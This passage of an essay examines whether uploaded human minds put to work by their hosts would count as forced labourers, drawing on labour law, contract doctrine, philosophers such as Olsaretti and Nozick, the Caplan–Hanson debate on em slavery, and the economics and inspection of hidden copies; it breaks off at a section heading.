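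Serena Olsaretti holds in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice is non-voluntary if a person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, whoever is to blame for the lack of one. In one of her examples, a woman called Daisy lives in a city in a desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she would die on the way, so she doesn't stay voluntarily. Another woman, Wendy, lives in a city with an electric fence around it, but she stays voluntarily because she has everything she wants there and no wish to leave.

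Ruth is in Daisy's position even when she owns her machine. Nobody threatens her, but she works because she would otherwise stop running. The verdict would change under all three arrangements if she had an acceptable alternative, such as enough savings to run at human speed on the interest, as long as her host let her live on it. Running slowly might be acceptable to a copy with no family, but perhaps not to someone with a young daughter.

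Under Olsaretti's definition, an upload who loves tax returns and would do them anyway works voluntarily, as Wendy stays voluntarily, even if her host would delete her for stopping. Hanson expects investors to favour workaholics, so a law based only on a worker's own motives might clear a host that had chosen people who would never refuse. The American statute partly avoids this problem because its test is what would make a reasonable person in the worker's circumstances keep working.

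The philosophers disagree most about cases where a host is entitled to delete a worker who has nowhere else to go. Nozick would call her work voluntary, while Cohen and Olsaretti would not. If the host has no right to delete her, and she works only because she has no acceptable alternative, her work isn't voluntary even by Nozick's account.

### Which arrangements count as forced labour

The table applies each test to Ruth, assuming that the law treats her as a person and that her employer would delete her for refusing to work.

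| Test | The employer is the host | The host is a separate firm | Ruth owns the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 convention | Yes | Probably not, unless the two firms act together | No |
| Debt bondage, 1956 | Only if she, or someone who controls her, has pledged her work for a debt on abusive terms | Same | Same |
| Peonage, *Bailey* | Yes, if she owes her employer money | Only if her employer is also her creditor and stops her quitting | Same as with a separate host |
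| *Kozminski* | Probably | No | No |
| "Serious harm" statute | Yes | Only if her employer exploits the threat of deletion | No, unless someone threatens her machine, her power or other serious harm |
| Indian ruling of 1982 | Only if she earns less than a legal minimum wage | Same | Same |
| Nozick | Involuntary if the host has no right to delete her | Same | Voluntary |
| Zimmerman | Coercive if the host keeps her from something much better | Not coercive | Not coercive |
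| Olsaretti | Involuntary if she works for lack of an acceptable alternative | Same | Same |

An employer that hosts its own workers could therefore avoid much of the law by selling its servers to an independent company. Ruth would do the same work for the same $12, and the new owner would delete her if she lost the job and couldn't pay. If the employer kept control of the buyer, a court might treat the two companies as one. After a genuine sale, Ruth would fear deletion just as much but have much less chance of proving forced labour.

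## Could someone agree in advance to work for their existence?

A host accused of forcing Ruth to work might answer that she agreed to it before the scan. In *Upload*, an Amazon comedy series that began in 2020, a company called Horizen scans dying people and runs them in a digital afterlife, where it can edit, slow or delete them depending on their membership plan and whether someone has paid. The legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin point out in JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021) that customers give up even their legal personhood by accepting Horizen's terms of service. The hero, Nathan, accepts them while dying on a hospital gurney. He can then no longer own property, make contracts or sue, and his girlfriend controls what he buys, wears and eats.

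Horizen also owns whatever its uploads create. Marinotti and Lubin think fear of deletion could therefore force the uploads into endless creative work, and they believe California's courts would uphold the terms.

### Terms nobody can negotiate

Nathan's agreement is a contract of adhesion, a standard form that the stronger party offers on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Courts usually enforce such contracts, but in California they can refuse if the contract is unconscionable. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *OTO, L.L.C. v. Kho* (2019), a customer has to prove both that the signing was unfair, through pressure or hidden terms, and that the terms are too harsh or one-sided. Courts apply a sliding scale, so the more unfair the signing was, the less harsh the terms need to be.

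Marinotti and Lubin think Nathan would fail to show that the terms were harsh. Courts in the series don't treat uploads as persons, so they wouldn't consider mistreating one harsh.

This seems too pessimistic. Under *CA Civ Code Section 1670.5*, a court asks whether the contract was unconscionable when the parties made it, and at that time Nathan was a living man with full legal rights, which he gave up to a company that could delete him. His signing was also less fair than Kho's. Kho's employer, a car dealer, sent a porter to his workspace with an arbitration agreement that Kho had to sign to keep his job. The porter waited while he signed, and because the dealer paid by the piece, time spent reading would have cost Kho money. The arbitration paragraph ran to 51 lines of tiny print. The court refused to enforce the agreement, and *Sliding Scales of Justice*, a study in the *California Law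 Review*, attributes this largely to the unfair signing. In a February 2026 decision quoted in GMSR's *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc*, the same court required close scrutiny of the terms after a very unfair signing and held that judges should read ambiguous terms against whoever drafted them.

Winning might not help Nathan much, though. A court can strike out the waiver, but he still won't be a legal person if the law doesn't recognise uploads as persons.

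The contract is awkward for the host too. If Ruth's upload isn't a person, she can't make a binding promise, and the host has to rely on owning her. If she is, the host has an ordinary labour contract, and under *Bailey* it can sue her for damages if she quits but can't make her stay.

California's Labor Code also prevents an employer from enforcing a personal services contract against an employee for more than seven years. The actress Olivia de Havilland relied on this rule in 1944, after Warner Bros. had suspended her several times and added the suspensions to her term. An appeal court held that the seven years were calendar years. This reading would help an upload whose host had paused her, because the paused time would count toward the seven years. But an upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience seven thousand years before the contract could no longer be enforced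 against her.

### Which Ruth made the promise?

If the scan destroys Ruth's brain and the host runs one upload, the upload is much like a later self. People have to keep promises they made when they were younger, and the upload remembers making this one. But if the host treats her as the same person who promised to work, it should also treat her as the same person who owns Ruth's $100,000. She could then live on the interest and pay damages for leaving the job.

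Suppose instead that the scan leaves the original alive. Ruth signs the contract, and after the scan there are two women who remember signing it. The original goes home with the fee, and the copy starts ten years of work on tax returns. Before the scan, Ruth might have thought she was taking a risk with her own future, since she could expect to wake up as either woman. If the two are still the same person afterwards, the original owes the work too, but if they aren't, Ruth has promised somebody else's labour, which contract law doesn't normally allow.

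As with a child, someone else decided that the copy would exist and on what terms, and parents can't sign a child up for a lifetime of work. But unlike a newborn, the copy wakes up with the opinions of a woman who has just agreed to prepare tax returns, so she may be quite happy with the arrangement.

One possible compromise is to let a copy cancel the agreement after waking. In most American states, someone who signed a contract as a minor has a similar right to cancel it within a reasonable time of becoming an adult. The copy would need money to keep running after she cancelled, since she could not realistically refuse the work if she would otherwise stop running that night, but a month at human speed would cost only 83 cents.

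The promise is harder to interpret if the host later copies the upload. Suppose Ruth promised ten years of work and the host runs a thousand copies of her. The contract could mean that each copy owes ten years, for a total of ten thousand years of labour, or that they owe ten years between them, which is less than four days each. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, much as we hold a person responsible for what she did years ago. That would support the second reading, and so would California's rule about ambiguous terms. A careful host would avoid the ambiguity by writing "each copy" into the contract, and a court would then have to decide whether Ruth could agree on behalf of a thousand people who didn't exist yet.

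Copying also lets a host keep trying until it gets consent. It could save Ruth's state just before the negotiation, run her for an hour and try to persuade her. If she refused, it could delete that hour and try a different approach. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, 459 attempts would give the host a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one signature. Running them would cost about 52 cents. The Ruth who signed would remember only one conversation. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would allow this kind of experiment on a person's psychological weaknesses, and that whatever worked on one copy could then be used on all of them. A judge who asked Ruth about pressure or time to think, as the California court did in Kho's case, would not learn about the earlier refusals, because the evidence of them would be in the host's logs.

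### Renting, borrowing or being owned

Hanson's writings describe three ways to pay for a new copy. The copy can rent her hardware, start life with a loan to repay, or be owned by someone else. For the table, suppose that $6 of her $10 running cost pays for the machine and $4 for power and repairs, and that she owes another $2 a year for her training. The borrower buys her machine on credit and repays $6 a year.

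| | She rents | She borrows | Somebody owns her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop her | The host, if she doesn't pay | The lender, by taking the machine | The owner, at any time |
| What she keeps from $12 a year | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| What she keeps from $15 a year | $3 | $3 | Nothing |
| What happens if she earns $8 a year | She can't pay the host, who may evict her | She can pay for power but not the whole loan | Her owner loses money by running her |

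At a wage of $12 a year, the three copies live about equally well, so an original deciding whether to be copied might not look closely at the terms. But the terms matter when wages change. The owned copy gains nothing if her wage rises. If the borrower's wage falls to $8, she can keep running as long as the law stops the lender from taking her machine.

Neither the borrower nor the owned copy agreed to her terms after she came into existence. The borrower's position is easier to fix. Children don't have to pay their parents' debts themselves, although creditors can claim against the parents' estate. A similar rule could let the borrower give up the machine, keep her file and owe nothing more. The lender would bear some of the risk of creating her, but she would still need another machine to run on.

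### May anyone sell herself?

Ownership also raises the question of whether the law should enforce the arrangement even if the copy agrees to it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself as a slave. He reasoned that we usually leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but this choice gives up all later use of that liberty.

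Mill's argument is weaker if the seller is about to die. Suppose Ruth is dying and has no savings, and a company will scan her only if she becomes its property. Refusing won't preserve her liberty, because she will be dead. If she accepts, she will at least be alive, and her owner might one day free her.

Robert Nozick thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Ruth's case shows why someone might want that option, or a milder version of it. Suppose the scan costs $20 and she offers to repay it with ten years' work, at $2 a year after running costs. If the company can't legally hold her to the ten years, it may not scan her. Many Europeans in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries paid for their passage to America in a similar way, usually with four to seven years of labour.

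But a right to quit needn't prevent the deal. If one in five uploads left at once and never paid, the company could recover its costs by collecting $25 from each of the others. Ignoring interest, Ruth would have to work for twelve and a half years instead of ten. In return, she could leave if the company treated her badly, which seems well worth the extra time. Nozick's position is also of limited use to hosts, because it allows people to sell only themselves. If a copy is a separate person, her original has no more right to sell her than to sell a sister.

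The economist David Ellerman argues that people can't sell themselves, even willingly. Someone who sells a van no longer decides where it goes, but a worker can't transfer her decisions in that way. If an employee helps his boss rob a bank, a court will convict them both, whereas the van they used has no legal responsibility. A slave contract treats the worker as a tool even though she still makes decisions, but the law holds her responsible as a person if she commits a crime. Taney's ruling on the enslaved woman Amy is an example.

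This argument applies to a dying woman as much as to anyone else, so it avoids the difficulty with Mill's. But Ellerman also uses it against ordinary employment, which he regards as renting a person, and he thinks workers should own the firms they work in. By his reasoning, an upload's employment contract would be invalid even if she had large savings and a generous salary. Many people will think that goes too far. Soldiers also remain responsible for their crimes, yet an army can punish them for leaving. A worker can't give up her responsibility, but that doesn't show that every binding promise to serve is void.

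A host can't take over Ruth's decisions, then, but it might be able to change what she wants.

### Consent made to order

Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not be put to work without it. They add that consent isn't always enough to protect even a mind as capable as a human adult. Someone may have engineered the consent, or employers' demand for compliant workers may lead one unusually compliant individual to copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

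Suppose a company scans a thousand people and offers each of them $12 a year with no right to quit. All but one refuse, and the company makes a million copies of the one who accepts. Every worker in the trade has consented, although 99.9 per cent of the people who heard the offer turned it down. Workers' consent is usually some evidence that a job's terms are acceptable, because people who dislike the terms can stay away, but here it shows only that one person was willing to accept them.

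A person who agreed to be copied and to work for her existence may not have been wronged if she understood the offer and likes the work. People who refused the offer are worse off, because they now have to compete with her copies. A minimum standard that no worker can waive would protect them, as minimum wage laws do today. It might also protect her. Bostrom and Shulman think we should avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if that mind would approve of its own creation.

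The philosopher Steve Petersen defends engineering people to want to serve. In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), he imagines a machine, the Person-o-matic, that can make people to order, including people who love doing laundry. These people would have no earlier wishes to override, and they would spend their lives doing what they enjoy. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Safety and Alignment*, calls Petersen's defence influential but thinks we have a duty to give the people we create adequate self-respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry about "cheerfully suicidal" servants, whose cheerfulness might persuade their makers that nothing is wrong. They would require any AI with the moral status of a human to have self-respect and the freedom to explore values that its makers didn't choose.

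Even if Petersen is right about the laundry lovers, his defence doesn't cover uploads, who start with the wishes of someone who has already lived. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a similar point about Emma, a fictional AI whose makers can't make her endorse her servitude wholeheartedly from the start. An uploaded human would normally have some self-respect too. *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* argues that people with self-respect should be ready to rebel if others oppress them enough. A host that wanted Ruth to serve it gladly would have to remove that readiness.

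Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that even servants made from scratch lack full autonomy, because their makers chose their desires for the makers' own benefit. He sets aside brainwashing that overwrites earlier desires, but an example he borrows from the philosopher Alfred Mele fits Ruth well. Ann is a hardworking graduate student. Beth is less industrious but doing well in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her into becoming Ann's psychological twin. The two women now want the same things, but Beth has lost much of her autonomy because of how she came to want them. A host that edited Ruth to love tax returns would be doing what the dean did to Beth.

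Bales thinks a person's autonomy is impaired if she has her desires because they serve her creator. It isn't clear that this objection applies to the million copies of the woman who accepted the company's offer. The company made them because their desires suited it, but those desires came from an ordinary human life. The objection applies even less to an upload who dislikes her job and works only to pay to keep running, since Bales defines a willing servant as one who wants to serve for its own sake.

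Ruth might also ask for the edit herself, so that she enjoys the tax returns she may have to prepare for centuries. By Olsaretti's definition, the edit could immediately make her work voluntary. Bostrom and Shulman think that changes to a digital mind's motives could help it break unwanted habits or adapt to new needs. They also worry about pressure from employers, and about changes that remove the desire to change back.

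One safeguard they suggest is to let an earlier saved state see the effects of the change and approve or veto it. Running the earlier Ruth for a day would cost less than three cents. Someone other than the host would have to keep her file and arrange the meeting. Otherwise the host could try one saved state after another until it found a Ruth who approved, just as it can try 459 sales pitches.

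## Would competition lead to the enslavement of digital workers?

A host that couldn't get Ruth's consent, even by engineering it, might put her to work without it. In the summer of 2016, Caplan and Hanson argued on their blogs about whether competition would push employers to make most digital people work without consent. Hanson had written in *The Age of Em* that pain would rarely be useful for motivating ems, since employers in advanced industries hardly ever use it today. On Bet On It, Caplan objected that employers hold back only because free workers would quit if their bosses hurt them. His counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, feared execution if they failed, and soon built a bomb.

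Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had never ruled out slavery, and had only said there was no good reason to expect it for most ems. He argued that most people in history weren't slaves, even when competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work. He thought the few hundred most productive people alive were the best guide to ems, and asked who believed that torture would make those people more productive in the long run. Caplan replied that he did believe it would, if they weren't free to quit.

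### Why Caplan expects slavery

Caplan predicted that "a large majority" of ems would be slaves, correcting Hanson's summary that he expected all of them to be. He thinks most humans would lack sympathy for ems and wouldn't see them as human, and neither would their courts. He argues that the people who made the first copies could then choose whose brains to copy and what situation the copies woke up in, and would choose slavery if it were profitable. As the em economy grew, treating ems well would cost humans more and more, so they would have little reason to relent.

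Owners would also look for docile people to copy. Caplan points out that a docile slave saves her owner the expense of frightening her, which is why slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". Copying someone who is already docile would be quicker than breaking someone, and a workforce of such copies probably wouldn't revolt.

Caplan's most original argument concerns information. Suppose an owner orders a human slave to prepare 40 tax returns a week and she finishes 30. He can't tell whether she is slacking or can't do 40. If he sets a quota that only the best tenth of his workers can meet, he has to punish the other nine-tenths, most of them for nothing. Caplan thinks this ignorance is why owners often rewarded slaves as well as threatening them. But the owner of an em could run a few dozen copies of her, threaten them with death, and see how many returns they finished. If they finished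 40, he could demand 40 from every later copy and punish any who fell short.

The test is less informative than Caplan suggests, because it shows only what Ruth can do with the returns it includes. To find out how long an unusual case should take, her owner would have to give the same case to a second copy. At the invented running cost used throughout, duplicating a whole year of her work would cost $10, though duplicating one return in fifty would cost only 20 cents. He would also need to be able to recognise good work, because two frightened copies of the same accountant might well take the same shortcut, and comparing their work wouldn't reveal it.

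Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he regards his scenario as a great outcome, in which humans become enormously rich and the ems feel nothing. Anyone who thinks ems would be conscious has to see the same forecast as a warning.

### Four ways to control a worker

Caplan told Hanson to read the literature on slavery but cited no particular studies. Hanson summarized that literature in *The Future of Slavery*. He treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as three separate rights, which different people can hold, and describes four common ways of dividing them. The table shows how each would apply to a copy of Ruth who earns $12 a year and costs $10 to run.

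| Package | What it involves | Past examples | What it might mean for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | An owner controls her pain, her actions and her income | Galley rowers, silver miners, cotton pickers | Her owner dictates each step, hurts her if she is slow and keeps the $2 |
| Mixed control | She decides many details of her work, rarely suffers pain and keeps some income or status | Domestic slaves, and slaves with complex jobs or good chances of escape | She organizes her own work and keeps 50 cents |
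| Debt | She owes a fixed sum or a share of her income, but chooses her job and where she lives | Many slaves in southern US cities, and sharecroppers | She picks her employer and host, and pays her creditor $1 a year |
| Ransom | She or her associates buy back the rights | Slaves who bought their freedom | Her aunt buys her file, or the copy borrows the price |

A worker often borrows her ransom from someone better placed to motivate and monitor her, which leaves her in debt. Hanson notes that free people also sell something like mixed control whenever they take a traditional job, and that the harder it is to change jobs, the closer they come to this kind of slavery. By that measure, an upload whose employer won't release her file is very close to it.

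Hanson expects competition to favour whichever arrangement gets the most out of a worker. Full control works well when an overseer can see every movement, but badly for accountancy, because an accountant knows more about the work than her owner and can damage it without his noticing. Most em jobs would be complex, so Hanson expects mixed control or debt to be more efficient. He also thinks owning the worker would add little to either, since slavery hurts motivation.

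He concedes that full control would probably be more efficient in some jobs, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill all of those jobs. He also concedes that it would become easier to monitor workers and prevent their escape. But he thinks stronger states, better credit markets and more complex work would weigh against slavery, as would the option of running slowly, which lets poor ems stay free.

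Hanson's history is less reliable. He puts slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the US South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, responded that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. The figure for the South is much too low, since about a third of the people in the slave states were slaves in the 1860 census. They were still a minority, as Hanson says, but a digital economy with the same proportion of slaves would be a catastrophe.

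Hanson found no direct data on docility. Psychologists group it with passivity, which tends to go with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive in most jobs today. Buyers in the American South paid more for slaves with artisan skills, which supports him, but they also paid more for a guarantee that a slave wouldn't run away, so they seem to have valued at least one kind of docility.

### Which premises matter most

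Caplan's case depends most on the law. If courts treated ems as persons, owning one would be a crime however productive she was, and employers who wanted slaves would have to hide them. Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, doubts that the law would start out as Caplan expects. The first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. This is a good argument about successful people in mid-career, who could refuse to be scanned without guarantees, but it is much weaker for someone who is dying and has no savings. It also gives little reason to expect decent treatment for a copy made decades later, and Hanson admits he can't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery won't change.

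People might deny ems their freedom out of fear as well as for profit. The two men debated again that October, and Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 per cent. Even a 3 per cent chance might lead voters to support strict control of ems, even if this made ems less productive.

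Hanson's case depends on how threats affect skilled work. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says that none of the many dozens of productivity articles he used for his book found robot-like workers or tortured slaves to be the most productive in modern jobs. Caplan is right that research on workers who can quit is weak evidence about workers who can't. Better evidence would come from skilled slaves, whose owners often gave them rewards and some independence. Hanson thinks owners did this because skilled work goes better that way, whereas Caplan thinks they didn't know how much to demand. No owner in history could test copies of a slave, so the historical record can't easily show which explanation is right.

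Stalin's scientists come closest to Caplan's conditions, and Caplan admits they are only one example. They also had more than fear to motivate them, since Stalin rewarded the leading ones with money, cars and country houses after the first successful test in 1949.

A commenter on Caplan's post noticed a gap in Hanson's reasoning. A slave owner can offer every reward an employer can, and can also make threats. So even if rewards work best, ems might be well-treated slaves instead of free workers. Hanson's best answer is probably that slaves have little reason to trust their owners' promises. A slave can do nothing if her owner promises to free her in ten years and then changes his mind, unlike an accountant, who can sue an employer for not paying a promised bonus.

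Hanson's view of daily life is therefore more convincing, since full control seems a poor way to run an accounting firm. But this gives ems little protection against being owned. If the law allowed ownership, an owner could adopt Hanson's mixed control and still keep most of what his ems earned.

### The profit from a hidden copy

Even where slavery is illegal, someone could secretly copy Ruth and enslave the copy. Hanson, in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, argues that high wages would make this tempting. If an em costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, the owner of a hidden copy gains $90 a year by selling her work, compared with $2 if the wage is $12. Hanson thinks it might be very hard to find such copies without continually inspecting every object that could contain a computer. He calls it "far more robust" to let wages fall to near subsistence, which would remove most of the temptation.

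Running a hidden copy pays if

market wage − running cost > secrecy + supervision + lost motivation + expected penalty

where each term is an amount per copy per year. Lost motivation is the value of the work she doesn't do, or does badly, because she is a slave. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught in a given year multiplied by the fine, or by whatever sum the owner would pay to avoid prison.

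Suppose secrecy costs $1, supervision costs 50 cents, and a slave does 10 per cent less work than a free copy. The table also includes a wage of $40, near the top of the range Hanson expects.

| Market wage | Wage minus running cost | Left after secrecy, supervision and lost motivation | Fine that removes the profit if the chance of getting caught is 1 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $90 | $78.50 | $7,850 |
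| $40 | $30 | $24.50 | $2,450 |
| $12 | $2 | a loss of 70 cents | none needed |

At a wage of $12, lost motivation alone uses up more than half of the $2. A reader commenting on *The Future of Slavery* argues that if ems earned only 0.1 per cent more than subsistence, a monitoring program that cost 0.1 per cent as much as the em would use up the whole surplus. The same reader suggests that an owner could spend less by raising one em where punishment was constant, copying her, and only pretending that he would punish the copies. The cost of frightening her would then be spread over a million workers.

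Hanson's post doesn't discuss why wages are high, but the reason also matters. If a legal limit on copying has raised accountants' wages to $500, an owner can run a hidden copy without a permit and gain $490. But if accountants earn $50 because computers are scarce, the owner needs a computer too. He could rent it to a free accountant for nearly $50, so he gains very little by running a slave on it. Hanson's warning therefore applies mainly to limits on copying and to minimum wages, and much less to wages that are high because computers are scarce.

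Hanson's remedy of near-subsistence wages would protect Ruth by making her not worth stealing, but it would also leave every honest worker poor and forced to keep working or stop running. If one accountant in a hundred had a hidden copy when wages were $100 a year, cutting wages to $12 would take $88 a year from each of the hundred accountants to protect that one copy. This might still be worth it if the hidden copies' lives were terrible enough, but Hanson's post doesn't make that comparison.

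### Serfs, land and the Black Death

Hanson took the argument from a 2006 piece on Russian serfdom by the economist Paul Krugman. Krugman's reasoning follows a hypothesis that Evsey Domar presented in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) and published as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970).

Domar wanted to explain why Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, were serfs a century later. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow was constantly at war and couldn't support its army from taxes, so it gave its soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But Russian conquests along the Volga had opened up vast areas of better soil, and many peasants left the centre of the country. Landowners had to compete for those who remained, and the great lords outbid the soldiers. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

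Suppose a family can grow 100 bushels of grain on free land and needs 30 to live. A landowner who wants to hire the family has to offer about 100, which leaves nothing for him. If the law stops the family from leaving, he can take up to 70. As the population grows and land runs short, an extra family might add only 30 bushels to the harvest. The landowner can then hire a free family for 30 and live on the rent from his land. In Domar's words, "they become free provided they stay poor," because the landowner no longer gains anything by owning people.

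Domar knew that western Europe after the Black Death didn't fit his theory. The plague of 1348 killed so many people that land became plentiful and labour scarce, yet serfdom never returned to England. He considered whether landlords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but English wool exports had fallen. He had to fall back on a political explanation. The plague had probably hit some estates harder than others, and landlords who had lost most of their peasants would have wanted other landlords' peasants to be free to move.

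Other historians, including Michael Postan, Douglass North and Robert Thomas, argued that labour shortages helped the peasants because empty farms and town workshops gave serfs somewhere else to go (Klein and Ogilvie, *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, 2018). Robert Brenner rejected both explanations, because serfdom declined in western Europe after the plague but grew harsher in the east. In 2011 Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky showed how both effects could operate at once. Scarce labour can make coercion more profitable by raising the price of what landlords sell, but it can also make coercion harder by improving the serfs' alternatives, and either effect could be larger.

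Klein and Ogilvie tested this on 11,670 serf villages in eighteenth-century Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. The villages shared one legal system, which avoided many of the political differences that confuse comparisons between countries. Villages with more land per household owed more forced labour. In villages with under 12 hectares per household, which made up three-quarters of the total, 10 per cent more land meant about 2 to 3.4 per cent more forced human labour. The effect was around three times as large when serfs had to bring their animals. Nearby towns hardly helped the serfs, since they were small and often restricted competition from rural craftsmen.

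In a later version of the study, *Was Domar Right?*, Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) tried to establish that land scarcity was the cause, rather than just correlated with the cause. They used land per household in 1654 across 5,199 villages to isolate differences that existed a century before the labour was recorded. Domar's effect remained, although it shrank as land became more plentiful and disappeared in the villages with the most land. Landlords also used serfs mainly for unskilled work that was easy to supervise, and hired servants and labourers for work that needed care. This supports Hanson's view of complex jobs, though only for farms.

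The Bohemian evidence makes it plausible that a digital worker's owner would gain more from coercion when wages were high. But the Bohemian state returned runaway serfs to their landlords, while the owner of a hidden copy would have to conceal her from the state. A copy locked in a private computer, however, would have no empty farm or town to run to, so she would lack what freed English serfs, if Postan was right about the cause. High wages might also encourage hosts to lobby for laws against digital personhood, so that they wouldn't need to hide copies.

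### Could slavery pay even at subsistence wages?

Low wages remove the profit from slavery only if slaves produce no more than free workers. Domar wrote down the comparison an owner would make. He will free his slaves only if

free worker's output − slave's output > free worker's wage − slave's subsistence

If free workers earn just enough to live on, an owner gains by freeing his slaves as long as free workers produce even slightly more. But if fear makes slaves produce more, he gains by keeping them, however low wages fall. Suppose Ruth does $12 worth of work a year as a free woman and $15 worth when her owner threatens her with pain. If she costs $10 a year to run, a hidden copy of her working under threat brings in a surplus of $5 a year, even if competition has pushed the free wage down to $10. Hanson thinks threats of pain plausibly raised output on American plantations, so his remedy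 could fail for digital work that is simple and easy to check.

An owner can also save money by denying a slave time off. If he replaces her with a fresh copy after every eight-hour shift, like Hanson's short-lived workers, he pays only $3.33 a year. At a market wage of $12, he gains $8.67 instead of $2, without getting extra work out of her. With the same costs for secrecy, supervision and lost motivation as before, his profit would be almost $6. He loses the $8.67 gain if free copies work on the same terms and bring the wage down to $3.33.

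Competition could spread the use of threats even if no one owned digital workers. If fear made accountants more productive, copies who agreed to work under threat of pain would take jobs from those who refused. Neither a low wage nor a ban on slavery that made an exception for consent would prevent this.

### Searching private computers

If inspectors could find hidden copies, they could prevent slavery even if wages were high. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that could hold a digital mind, including private computers. They suggest something like child protective services, since an owner could create, imprison, mistreat and kill a digital person inside a machine without anyone outside noticing.

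They also suggest a way to search a computer without exposing its owner's secrets. A digital mind would run on the owner's machine with full access, report whether it had found a crime, and then delete its memories of the search. Its source code could be public, so the owner could check that it wouldn't leak his clients' tax records, and the authorities could check that it would report a hidden accountant.

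Publishing the code doesn't prove that the owner is running it. He could run a fake inspector that always reports an empty machine, or give the real one access to only part of his hardware. The authorities would need some tamper-resistant way to confirm what was running and on which processors. They would also have to know that the computer existed.

Small operations could be very difficult to find. If all of the $4 assumed earlier for power and repairs went to electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a copy would use 40 kilowatt-hours a year, or less than five watts. A hundred hidden copies would use about as much power as a gaming computer. A million would use over four megawatts, which the electricity company would notice. At a wage of $12, a hundred copies earn only $200 a year after running costs, so a criminal would need an operation large enough to attract attention. At $100, the same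 hundred earn $9,000. Inspection is therefore hardest at the wages that make slavery most profitable.

Inspectors could also compare what a firm sells with the number of workers it declares. If an accounting firm declares ten workers but has the output of a thousand, inspectors would have reason to suspect that it uses undeclared workers, although it might only be using ordinary software.

#### Encryption

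Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so an inspector who read the whole memory would see only scrambled numbers. This is currently too expensive to make slavery profitable. On ordinary processors it typically makes a computation thousands of times slower, and even a thousandfold slowdown would raise Ruth's running cost to $10,000 a year. At a wage of $100, the method would be profitable only if it multiplied her running cost by less than ten.

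Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, also shows that no program can inspect every possible program and always decide correctly whether it will behave in a particular way. But a tax inspector doesn't have to understand every conceivable set of accounts, and can penalize a business that keeps unreadable ones. The law could similarly restrict large computers to approved kinds of program, or require their owners to prove what an encrypted program does. That would burden many people with honest reasons for secrecy, including digital people who encrypt their own files so that nobody can steal them.

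#### Cost and privacy

An inspector who cost as much to run as Ruth would cost less than three cents a day, so annual visits would be cheap. But they wouldn't achieve much, because a hidden copy running at a thousand times human speed could do a year's work in under nine hours, and her owner could delete her long before the next visit. Continuous inspection would be more effective, but if each inspector watched ten people, it would add $1 a year to each person's running cost, which an accountant who keeps only a few cents of her wage couldn't pay.

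Privacy is a more serious objection when people live inside the computers. An inspector with full access to a host's machines could read the thoughts of every upload on them. Erasing the inspector's memories afterwards would prevent gossip, but Ruth might still object to the search, as most people would object to a stranger reading their diary even if the stranger promised to forget it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that legal monitoring may need to cover even harm entirely within an AI's private thoughts, because a powerful mind might be able to create and abuse other minds there. A government could also make a small edit to a program that searches for slaves so that it reports dissidents instead, and publishing the code would let people see the change but wouldn't prevent it.

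Better security would avoid some of these searches by making Ruth's file harder to steal. In the exchange with Caplan, Hanson pointed to operating systems that programmers can mathematically prove are secure, and to designs that limit what each part of a system can do. These could keep out an outside thief, but they would help less against Ruth's own host, who controls the machine and already has the file.

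#### After a hidden copy is found

An inspection could endanger a hidden copy, because she is evidence of the crime and her owner can delete her in a moment. To deter this, the penalty for deleting her would have to be much higher than the penalty for keeping her, and an owner who handed her over unharmed might deserve some leniency.

A protective service that rescued an enslaved digital worker would have to find her a host and pay for the hosting. A court could order her former owner to hand over the profit from her work. Suppose he had kept her for five years and running her at human speed cost $10 a year. At a market wage of $100 a year, the profit would be $450, and 5 per cent interest on that would let her run at more than twice human speed indefinitely. At a market wage of $12, the profit would be $10, and the interest would cover only a twentieth of human speed.

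## Would civil and political rights survive dependence on an employer?

Suppose the courts have settled every question about Ruth's legal status in her favour. She is a person and a citizen, and nobody may own her, delete her or copy her without her consent. She still works for the company that runs her, which pays her $12 a year and charges her $10 a year to keep her running.

Medieval English villeins were in a similar position. A villein could not leave his lord's manor without permission, but according to the legal historian Brian Simpson, he had a free man's rights against everyone except his lord. Cazzola, in *There Is in the Great Big Law Too Much Bad Little Law*, traces this mixture of public freedom and private subordination through English labour law to the Caribbean after slavery. Ruth may likewise have the same rights as anyone else against strangers, but the rights she might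 need to use against her host are most at risk.

### Leaving and striking

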